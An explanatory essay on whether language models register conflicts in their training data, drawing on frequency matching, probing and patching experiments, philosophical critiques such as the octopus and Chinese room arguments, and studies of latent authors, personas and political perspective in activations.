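# Can AI models understand conflicts in their own training data, and what would show it?

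## How contradictory text becomes part of a model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing (web pages, books, encyclopaedias, forum posts, computer code), adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. The writing they learn from contains contradictions because reference works get dates wrong, news goes out of date, and people on opposite sides of an argument all publish. Does a model trained on such writing understand the disagreement at all, or does it only hold several answers of different strength? Researchers can now test this by training models on deliberately contradictory text and examining the numbers inside them.

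Training data conflict when two or more texts give incompatible answers to the same question. This happens even in carefully edited sources. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) checked 700 facts from a random sample of English Wikipedia and estimated that at least 3.3% contradict something elsewhere in the encyclopaedia. The margin of error runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, and even the low end comes to more than 37 million facts. Over half of the contradictions they went on to collect are numerical, and about two in five of those are off by exactly one. Others are larger. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table of the dukes puts the creation of the title 23 years earlier. The open web presumably contains proportionally more contradictions,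 because nobody reconciles one page with another.

### From text to weights

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses the example prompt "The capital of Hungary is", for which a trained model is likely to predict "Budapest". To make this prediction, the model represents the prompt as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers using the model's weights, which are adjustable values, often billions of them, set during training. The intermediate results are called activations. After training, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the model computes new activations for each text.

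Training repeats one small correction many times. The model computes probabilities for the next token in a passage from the corpus, and the algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Fouilhé and colleagues give the training size of Pythia, a family of research models, as 300 billion tokens, and that of the newer Qwen3 family as a reported 36 trillion. The procedure does not check whether a passage is true or label it with its author's name. If the name or the date appears in the text, the model is trained to predict it like any other part of the passage.

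After training, only the model's weights, also called parameters, remain. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can produce from them with no document in the prompt. How much a model knows about a given point depends heavily on repetition. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes a correlation between how well models answer a factual question and how many related documents the corpus contains. When researchers removed those documents and trained again, the models did worse. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats the chance of recall as a power function of how often the fact occurs. A conflict in the corpus therefore does not guarantee a conflict in the model, because a rare answer may leave almost nothing in the weights.

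### Which conflicts are contradictions

Many texts that seem to contradict each other are compatible. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, had experts sort 458 search queries by how the top Google results disagreed. Their categories also fit training text fairly well. The experts' test for the mildest category was whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. Whether public transport is faster than driving, for example, depends on the city. Sources give 1933, 1937 and 1955 as the year Toyota started, but the full articles are about different divisions and different first cars.

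Outdated text is nearly as easy to reconcile if someone supplies the date. Argentina's footballers were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a page from 2024 and a page from late 2026 name different champions, and both were correct when written. The same is true of the web pages that put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 and 38. But a page with "currently" in it often has no date that a model could learn from.

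An error is different because adding a date or speaker can't make it true. For example, one source in the collection says the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out on 30 May 2017, but that was the date of its last episode. It premiered on 4 April. A workable way to tell an error from an outdated claim is to check whether both conflicting claims were true at some time. If they were, one is just outdated. Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation among their 458 queries, and suspect that search engines had already filtered most of it out. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same categories but, because five cases were too few, adds a version of the data with planted falsehoods. Errors are probably a larger share of a training corpus, because developers filter it but it hasn't also been through a search engine.

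Opposed viewpoints are the awkward case. For example, some medical sources recommend fasting for people with diabetes and others advise against it. Attributing each claim to its source produces two statements that can both be true, but they describe who holds which view, and the original claims about fasting remain incompatible. A program that attributed every claim would never contradict itself, but it might still give no indication of which claim is right. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) build this difference into their scoring in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. A model given misinformation or outdated text has to find the one correct answer, while a model given rival perspectives has to produce a balanced summary.

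Neither classification has a category for fiction, which makes up a large amount of the text in training corpora. A story's statement that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street conflicts with a biography's statement that Arthur Conan Doyle invented him, but adding "in the stories" to the first removes the conflict. Here, knowing who is speaking does resolve the contradiction, because the storyteller never presented the statement as fact.

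### Conflict in the weights and conflict in the prompt

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts by where the competing answers are when a model responds, rather than by what the texts are about, as above. In a context-memory conflict, a document in the prompt contradicts knowledge stored in the model's weights. In an inter-context conflict, two documents in the prompt contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, both answers are in the weights, so the conflict can exist even when the prompt contains only the question.

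A model's weights might favour Marconi as the inventor of radio. If the prompt includes a Russian encyclopaedia entry crediting Aleksandr Popov, the context conflicts with the model's memory. If it also includes an Italian entry crediting Marconi, there is a second conflict within the context. The usual symptom of an intra-memory conflict is that the model, given neither entry, answers Marconi to one wording of the question and Popov to another.

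Giving different answers to questions with the same meaning is only a symptom, but Xu and colleagues define intra-memory conflict by this behaviour. They list three causes, of which contradictory training text is the fundamental one. The second is sampling: most systems pick each token at random according to its probability, so identical prompts can yield different answers. The third is knowledge editing, in which engineers alter a few weights to update a fact and leave the old version partly in place. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, use the term for incompatible information about one subject stored in the weights, which is the more useful sense for asking what a model has learned from its training data.

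Most experiments on knowledge conflict put at least one of the rival answers in the prompt, where researchers can control it. Their results may not hold for conflicts in the training data, because a model has the full text of documents in its prompt but only what its weights retain from training. Even in prompt experiments, the results can depend heavily on wording. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital, and found that changing only the wording of the question shifted some models' reliance on memory by tens of percentage points.

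### One hundred documents about radio

The invention of radio is a good test case because the dispute is real and partly national. *Did Aleksandr Popov Invent Radio?*, a US government article from the Cold War, says that an American asked who invented radio will probably answer Marconi, and a Russian will answer Popov. The Russian case rests on Popov's demonstration of a radio-wave detector at St Petersburg University on 7 May 1895. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Who Invented Radio*, the Soviet Union made the date Radio Day fifty years later, and Russia still celebrates it. Some Americans favor Nikola Tesla. An American textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Marconi and the Inventors of Wireless Telegraphy*, dates a wireless system of Tesla's to 1892, before either Popov's or Marconi's work, but credits Marconi with the first patent. Linda Hall Library's *Alexander Popov* (2021) notes that Marconi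 won his Nobel Prize for developing radio, not for inventing it. The dispute is partly about what happened and partly about what counts as inventing radio.

A hypothetical corpus contains 100 documents, each with the words "The inventor of radio was" followed by a single name.

| Language | Marconi | Popov | Tesla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56 | 0 | 14 | 70 |
| Russian | 4 | 25 | 1 | 30 |
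| Both | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

Next-token training on this corpus moves the model towards giving Marconi a probability of 60%, Popov 25% and Tesla 15%. Suppose the model gives Marconi probability *q*. Each Marconi document raises Marconi's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *q*, and each other document lowers it by an amount proportional to *q*. With 60 Marconi documents and 40 others, the increases and decreases cancel when 60(1 − *q*) = 40*q*, which gives *q* = 0.6. The same calculation gives the figures for Popov and Tesla. This is called frequency matching, because each answer's probability matches how often it occurs in the training text.

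The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the documents. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. A model that matches the frequencies has an average penalty of about 0.94 per document. One that puts 98% on Marconi and 1% on each rival averages about 1.85, because it gave only 1% to the name used in each of the 40 documents that name someone else. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) states the general result that the average penalty equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

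These figures pool the two languages, which assumes the prompt contains no hint of either. But a real prompt has such hints, and some researchers think models use them to infer a latent source, meaning the unobserved author or group behind a text.

Probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 percent don't show that the model registers a dispute, because text with no dispute in it can produce the same numbers. Suppose 100 short stories contain the words "She ordered a", followed by "coffee" in 60, "tea" in 25 and "juice" in 15. A model trained on them ends up with the same spread, though nothing in the stories conflicts. Shuffling the names at random between the English and Russian radio documents would also remove the national division without changing the totals. The three probabilities therefore don't show that the names are rival answers or that Popov is linked to Russia. The weights could still hold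 this information, since a model that had it could produce exactly the same spread.

Trained models match the frequencies in their corpus less closely than the sum suggests. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly, so frequency matching predicts 50% for the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59%, measured against every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. When one false rule generated all the errors of a type, the figure was 48.8%, and about 49% in a model with 3 billion weights. When such false solutions outnumbered the correct ones four to one, the models gave the false solution the higher probability in 90% of pairs. With one false rule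 that was constructed differently, the correct solution got 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. Popov's supporters all give the same name, so the radio corpus looks more like the consistent errors than the random ones, and 60/25/15 is a reasonable baseline for it.

Later training distorts the baseline further. Nearly all current models finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for scoring well instead of for resembling the corpus. Xie and colleagues argue that this turns a slight preference for one answer into near-certainty. In Qwen3-4B, a small model trained this way, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.163. A further round of next-token training on selected examples cut it to 0.034. A finished chatbot might therefore assign almost all the probability to Marconi, which would be poor evidence that text crediting Popov had left no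 trace in its weights.

### Reading and changing activations

Because output probabilities are such weak evidence, researchers also look at activations. They train a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. To test whether activations differ when an answer is contested, one could run a model on a thousand questions with contested answers and a thousand with settled ones, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to separate the two groups using a weighted sum of the recorded numbers. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information that correlates with being contested. Yang and colleagues tested activations this way in an 8-billion-weight Llama model and could separate conflicting from consistent evidence, though the conflicts were in the prompt, not the training data. A successful probe does not show that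 the model uses the information. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a probe's accuracy on a set of facts differed by 40% from the accuracy of the same model's written answers.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular activations to produce an answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, lets the model finish computing, and compares the probability of a given answer with and without the swap. Pham and colleagues did this with invented people whose training biographies disagreed about facts such as which university they attended, copying in activations from a run about someone whose university was not in doubt. For radio, one might copy activations from a prompt that reliably yields "Popov" into a run on the bare question. If Popov's probability rises from 25% to 70%, the copied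 activations help cause that answer. They may still only make "Popov" more likely, without representing Marconi or the existence of a disagreement.

A historian of technology who is asked the same question knows that the claims conflict, who holds each one, why they differ and what would settle the matter. What would a model need, beyond three names weighted 60, 25 and 15, before it made sense to credit it with any of that knowledge?

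## The view that models hold rival answers and nothing more

Sceptics reply that no amount of text could give a model this understanding. On their view, a model trained on the radio corpus learns only three names, associated with the question to different degrees, and perhaps some memorised sentences about a dispute. Their best-known arguments are about whether computers understand language at all. The philosophers and linguists who made them weren't thinking of contradictory training data, but each argument has a fairly direct consequence for it.

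### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding *e* means recovering *i* from it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Training text contains only form, so a learner with nothing else has no way to pair expressions with intents.

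In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never come across a coconut, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often used that phrase. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what A means.

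Suppose a ship passes both islands at dusk, and A reports two masts while B reports three. If Bender and Koller are right, the octopus doesn't know that either message is about a ship, so it can't know that no ship fits both. It has only two strings of letters, each likely where it appears. The same would be true of a model that holds "Marconi" and "Popov" as rival answers.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that models' sentences have no literal meaning because models lack the necessary intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and in their view only the speaker's intention determines which. "Invented radio" is also ambiguous, since "invented" could mean "demonstrated first" or "patented first". If nobody meant anything by a model's "Popov invented radio", there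 is no fact about whether it contradicts the model's answer of "Marconi" a minute earlier.

However, their own account leaves a gap for reports of what other people said. They describe a speaker, Sita, who overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind was meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. The meaning of her report depends on the first speaker's intention, not hers. "Russian sources credit Popov" is a report of the same sort. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the idea that borrowing another speaker's intention in this way could replace having one's own in general, but the idea looks most plausible for reports of what other people claim.

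### The room with a perfect rule book

The philosopher John Searle made an older and broader argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His target was a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a story and some questions in Chinese, which he can't read, and a book of English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. With good enough rules, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of them. He concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand the story either, because it has nothing he lacks.

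Suppose one sheet in the room credits Marconi and another credits Popov. The book might have a rule for Searle to hand out Marconi's name 60 times in 100, and another to hand out the characters for "historians dispute this" when sheets disagree. He could follow the second rule perfectly without knowing there was a dispute.

The usual reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that a separate subsystem in his head would understand it, and Searle objects that they are assuming what they need to prove. He has a point, but his answer also assumes that nothing in him could understand Chinese unless he did.

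Searle's argument applies to any program, however it learned and however well it performs. He says it applies even to a robot with a camera, because the man inside would just receive more symbols. So no measurement of a model's answers or activations could count against the argument. But someone who accepts all of it can still ask whether a trained model is more like a rule book with an entry for disputes or one without, and researchers can measure that.

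Bender and Koller made a riskier claim, predicting that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with new situations. That premise now looks weak, because current chatbots give usable advice on situations that no one has written about. This doesn't cleanly refute their argument, since developers now also train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller allow that such data could teach some meaning. However, that allowance also means their argument doesn't cover most of the models people use.

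### Predicting a claim and believing it

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is in effect asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, just as "The Shire" is if the prompt is about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. To the reader one is fact and the other fiction, but the model's task is identical. Shanahan concludes that the bare model has no notion of truth or falsehood, because it can't do what people do with those words: go and look, ask someone who knows, or change their minds when the evidence goes against them.

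Shanahan compares a language model to an encyclopaedia, which contains knowledge but doesn't believe anything. Wikipedia gives two dates for the duchy of Châtellerault, but nobody would say that Wikipedia is undecided about which is right.

Shanahan imagines training data that conflict over a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the population adores and the other half loathes. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", the raw model might be equally likely to produce high praise or a crude insult. After further training with raters who favour neutral answers, it produces something like "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, the raters have only changed which words are likely. The model had no opinion of Frump to begin with and hasn't formed a balanced one through the extra training. A chatbot's careful answer about Marconi and Popov could have the same origin.

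Shanahan leaves open the possibility that a system built on a language model could have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word is misleading for a bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. It is more apt for a chatbot, more so for a chatbot that can retrieve web pages or run code, and still more for a robot that could walk over to a pot and see whether it is full.

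A lack of beliefs would stop a model from being inconsistent in the way a person is, but it wouldn't stop the model from registering that other people disagree. A juror who hasn't made up her mind can hear two witnesses contradict each other while believing neither, because she only needs to grasp that they can't both be right. To argue that a model has nothing to find inconsistent, the sceptic therefore can't rely on its taking neither claim as true, and needs Shanahan's stronger claim that the model has no notion of truth at all.

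The stronger claim rests on the model's lack of access to the world. This argument is convincing for the pot of water but less so for the history of radio, because no one can go and look at St Petersburg in 1895. Historians read patents, letters and each other's work, and Shanahan's list of ways to check a claim includes books and Wikipedia. A bare model can't fetch a document, but a historian without access to an archive can still know which documents would matter.

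Krestnikov's small models lend Shanahan's view some support. They favoured the truth over random errors but mostly not over consistent ones, so they seem to have been sensitive to regular patterns, which consistent falsehoods also have.

### What text alone can teach about disagreement

Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on their definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls their argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that the argument assumes meaning comes from reference, the link between a word and a thing. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They recognise a postage stamp by its role (you pay for it, and it gets a letter delivered), and would do so even if stamps were made of glass. Piantadosi and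 Hill think that meaning comes mostly from how concepts relate to each other, and that text reflects these relations because people who have the concepts wrote it. On this account, a model could learn that an inventor has to be first, and that two rivals can't both be first, without any contact with a radio.

Bender and Koller had already answered a version of this by saying that relations among expressions are a kind of "deep syntax", and that calling them meaning leaves out what language is for. But they concede that a system could perhaps learn deep syntax from form alone. This is a large concession for training-data conflicts, because incompatibility is a relation between expressions. Shanahan makes a similar concession about logic. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. "Gilfred is not splonky" just as clearly contradicts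 that conclusion.

There is even a proof that relations of this kind show up in the statistics of text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with a very simple kind of author, who picks sentences at random from everything he or she believes. Sentence *x* entails sentence *y* if *y* is true whenever *x* is. They prove that this holds exactly when

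*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*),

which means that *x* followed by *y* is as common as *x* followed by itself.

Suppose there are 100 such authors with ten beliefs each, and 60 of them believe that Marconi invented radio in Italy. The probability that a text opens with that sentence twice is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.006. All 60 also believe that Marconi invented radio, so the probability that this second belief follows the first is also 0.006. If only half of them think he deserved his Nobel Prize, the probability that this belief comes second is 0.003. None of them believes that Popov was the inventor, so the probability for that sentence is zero, even though it is common in other people's texts. An author who credits Marconi doesn't go on to credit Popov, whereas "coffee" and "tea" can both appear in one story. The 60/25/15 split doesn't include this information about which sentences occur together.

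The proof requires authors who disagree. If everyone who credited Marconi also believed that Paris is the capital of France, the frequencies would make the second belief look like a consequence of the first. Merrill and colleagues therefore assume that every possible set of beliefs has some chance of turning up among the authors. So contradiction in the corpus helps a learner work out which sentences follow from which.

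Real authors don't pick their beliefs at random. A second theorem covers authors who try to be informative and brief, but *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the theorem fits real text badly. Its test for entailment, applied to models including GPT-2 and Llama 2, picked out entailed sentences well above chance, and on the broad datasets it worked better for models that predicted text better. But entailed sentences tended to get higher scores, whereas the theorem predicts lower ones. This is probably because people repeat and explain themselves far more than the theory allows. So the models' probabilities reflect relations between meanings, though not in the way the proof describes. The experiment also grouped contradictory pairs with unrelated ones, so it is only indirect evidence about contradiction.

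The octopus, then, could learn a fair amount about the quarrel over the ship, including that "two masts" and "three masts" exclude each other and that A sends one and B the other. But why they differ, perhaps because of bad light, and what would settle it, another look, are facts about ships and eyesight, and Bender and Koller's argument still mostly holds for those. The argument is weaker for the dispute over radio, because the causes of that dispute and most of the evidence about it are in documents. A sceptic can still object that disagreements are between people rather than strings, so a record of which strings exclude each other falls short of understanding a disagreement. The main reply is that predicting text well requires a model of the people who wrote it.

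### Copied commentary

A chatbot asked who invented radio may well explain that Russians credit Popov and that the answer depends on what counts as inventing. This sounds like understanding, but many articles say the same thing. If the model trained on them, it could have memorised their account of the dispute along with the rival answers.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) say objections of this type work only if accepting the debunking explanation means rejecting the mental one, and the debunking explanation is the better of the two. They think the objection plausibly works against a model's reports of conscious experience, since training on human descriptions of experience would produce such reports even if the model had no experiences. They think it usually fails against claims that models reason, because predicting the next word doesn't exclude reasoning.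 For example, predicting the last word of "Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a reasoning task.

The radio answer falls somewhere between the two. A student who learns about the Popov dispute from a textbook also takes it from someone else's commentary, and nobody concludes from this that she doesn't understand it. So a model that copied its answer from commentary could still understand the dispute. But copying is a simpler explanation for the answer than the model having found the conflict among its own sources.

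Grzankowski and colleagues also complain that explanations based on training fit any output after the fact and predict nothing. The objection does make predictions if it means that the model has only memorised commentary. Such a model should be fluent about famous disputes but unable to discuss conflicts that no one has written about, such as those in the contradictory biographies that Pham and colleagues invented. It should also do badly on consequences that the commentary leaves out, such as whether a textbook that dates the first radio to 1892 supports Tesla's claim.

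The objection is strongest when a chatbot says it has seen conflicting accounts. People often write that about themselves, so a model could produce the sentence whether or not its own training data conflicted. Telling these cases apart requires an experiment that plants a conflict in the training data.

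## The view that models represent the people who disagree

The usual reply to the sceptics is based on the training task, which is to predict text. A writer's opinions and habits affect what they write, so a model that can tell from the first few lines what kind of person is writing will predict the rest better than one that can't. Because training rewards better prediction, a model trained on text by people who disagree should end up with some record of who gives which answer.

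### Adding up the sources

A model can't observe the latent source of a text, but it can estimate the source from the words so far. The best prediction is then a weighted sum over all the possible sources:

*P*(answer | context) = Σ *P*(source | context) × *P*(answer | source)

The first factor is the probability that a given source is writing, and the second is how often that source gives the answer. The formula assumes that the context affects the answer only by indicating which source is writing.

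In the radio corpus, 25 of the 30 Russian documents name Popov and none of the 70 English ones do. With no hint about the source, Popov's probability is 0.3 × 25/30 + 0.7 × 0, or 25%, which is frequency matching. Suppose someone has translated the Russian documents into English, so the language no longer distinguishes the sources. A prompt opens with words that are nine times as likely in a Russian document, perhaps a mention of St Petersburg University. The weights of 30 and 70 become 270 and 70, so the probability of a Russian source rises to 270/340, or about 79%. Popov's probability rises to 0.79 × 25/30, or about 66%. A second, independent hint of the same strength raises both probabilities further.

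| Hints in the prompt | Russian source | Marconi | Popov | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| One | 79% | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| Two | 97% | 15% | 81% | 4% |

Popov can't get above 83%, because a sixth of the Russian documents name someone else.

Training rewards a model for using these hints. A model that could always tell which group wrote a document would cut its average penalty per document from about 0.94 to about 0.51.

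A model that answers Marconi to one wording of the question and Popov to another is therefore not necessarily confused. If the second wording sounds like a translation from Russian, the formula also gives Popov.

However, the weights could produce the same predictions more crudely, by linking "St Petersburg" directly to "Popov" without representing a source. The two mechanisms should lead to different predictions when the subject changes. Soviet histories often credited Aleksandr Mozhaysky with the first aeroplane, so a model that had inferred a Soviet author from a passage about radio should assign Mozhaysky's name a higher probability in a later passage about flight, even if no training document mentions both men.

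### An encyclopaedia whose authors disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tried the idea on an artificial encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a second set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by one author, with no byline.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it generate more. The new articles contradicted each other, as the originals did. Individually, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. A probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to their average over A articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time. So the network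 had learned to represent the type of author, though nobody had labelled it, and that representation affected its output.

Andreas argues that real language models do something similar with real people. When they predict text, they sometimes infer a partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, which then shapes the continuation. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Very few people believe rutabagas are sentient, so a plausible continuation depends on what else someone with that belief would believe.

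Product reviews are a real corpus of this kind, since customers disagree about whether the same product is good. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single number in its activations predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Setting that number high or low made the network write praise or complaints.

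Andreas agrees with the sceptics that if the people who wrote a corpus hold incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect a model trained on it to hold any overall belief about a disputed claim. Any belief it expresses belongs to whichever author it is imitating at the time.

### Role play and personas

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds similarly compare a chatbot to an actor who can play any number of characters. The model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence narrows the range. In their example, a person playing twenty questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that claims to have picked one may reveal a different object each time the user regenerates its final answer, and each will fit the earlier answers. A chatbot that credits Popov on one run and Marconi on the next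 may likewise be playing two different characters.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, use "persona" for a cluster of authors with common features, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, which agree on vaccine safety and write in a similar style. Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn to separate truth from falsehood by using such clusters. If so, any trust in sources that a model learns would involve these clusters too.

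Their main evidence comes from Alpaca, a small chatbot, which they trained further on truthful answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers on other questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers cut the rate to 10%. The facts themselves could hardly have caused the gain, because learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help answer a question about climate. It seems more likely that the training moved the model from imitating one kind of speaker to imitating another. But "no" is often the right answer in that test, so a simple habit of answering "no" might explain part of the gain. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers still cut it to 31%.

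To see how a network uses a persona, Joshi and colleagues built a toy corpus of arithmetic in which named authors disagree about what the symbols mean. Given 3 and 2, an author who reads a symbol as addition writes 5, and one who reads it as subtraction writes 1. Some authors are reliable and use the correct meaning nearly every time, while others hardly ever use it. When the network had never seen a particular author use a symbol, it still predicted the right answer for reliable authors and a wrong one for unreliable authors. A direct link between a cue and an answer can't explain this kind of transfer. When the corpus had no reliable group, the network seemed to copy whichever author was most similar.

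Joshi and colleagues also probed the activations just before the answer. One probe recovered the correct answer at least 92% of the time, and another recovered the wrong answer at least 79% of the time, whichever author the prompt named. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were accurate at most 48% of the time. The network therefore seems to compute both answers and then select the one that matches the named author. They didn't test this in a large model, and a toy corpus with authors' names attached makes the task much easier than real text does.

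### When the next word doesn't reveal the source

The radio corpus and its shuffled version give the same probabilities for the name. In the original, however, the name Popov means the author must be Russian, which affects everything that follows, while in the shuffled version it gives no information about the author. Distinguishing the two cases can therefore help a model predict later text, even though its predictions for the name itself should be the same.

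Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained networks do this. They generated text from hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between unseen states and print a symbol with each move. Someone who knows how the machine works, but can't see its current state, can keep a list of probabilities, one for each state. Shai and colleagues call this list a belief state, though it needn't involve belief in the ordinary sense. When the machine prints a symbol *x*, the list *η* becomes

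*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability of moving from each state to each other state while printing *x*. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, is the sum of the new entries, so dividing by it makes them total one. If the state is the author, who stays the same throughout a text, the rule reduces to the radio calculation. For example, if the list is (0.7, 0.3) for English and Russian, and the opening words have a probability of 0.01 in an English document and 0.09 in a Russian one, multiplying gives 0.007 and 0.027, which rescale to 0.21 and 0.79.

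For one machine with three states, the possible lists of probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only on the machine's output of As, Bs and Cs. They then fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the correct probabilities, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which text, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure hadn't created the pattern by itself.

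A second machine is closer to the radio problem, because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's activations closely matched the distances between belief states (an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). The network had different activations for situations in which its next output was the same. Shai and colleagues found the full pattern only when they combined all the layers, so a researcher who probed just the last layer could miss it.

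These machines had three to five states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the different people in a training corpus could count as separate components of one large machine. A model would then have to work out which component it was reading. For natural language, the list of probabilities would be longer than the model's list of activations, so a real model could hold only a compressed version. Shai and colleagues also located the probabilities but didn't find the computation that updates them.

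### Liberals and conservatives in the activations

Researchers looking for the people behind real text have mostly studied American politics, where disagreements are well documented. Early studies asked the models directly. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians* (Wu, Nagler and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5 which of two US senators was more conservative, for all 5,151 possible pairs. The resulting scale correlated at 0.967 with one based on voting records. When the question was about gun control, the model placed Bernie Sanders in the middle of the Democrats rather than as the most liberal senator, so it was using more than party labels.

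Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three models with 7 billion weights each to write a statement as each of 552 American lawmakers, and recorded the activations before the statement began. They trained probes to predict each lawmaker's score on a liberal–conservative scale that political scientists derive from votes. Each probe used the activations of one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. The best probe in each model achieved a rank correlation of about 0.85 on lawmakers left out of its training, compared with about 0.15 for probes when the scores were randomly reassigned. Without further training, the lawmaker probes also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

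Kim and colleagues also pushed the models' essays to the left or right by adding the probes' directions to the activations. The correlation between the push and the essays' rated slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. In a balanced essay on immigration, a probe classified the supporters' arguments as liberal and the opponents' as conservative, so the activations changed when the essay switched sides.

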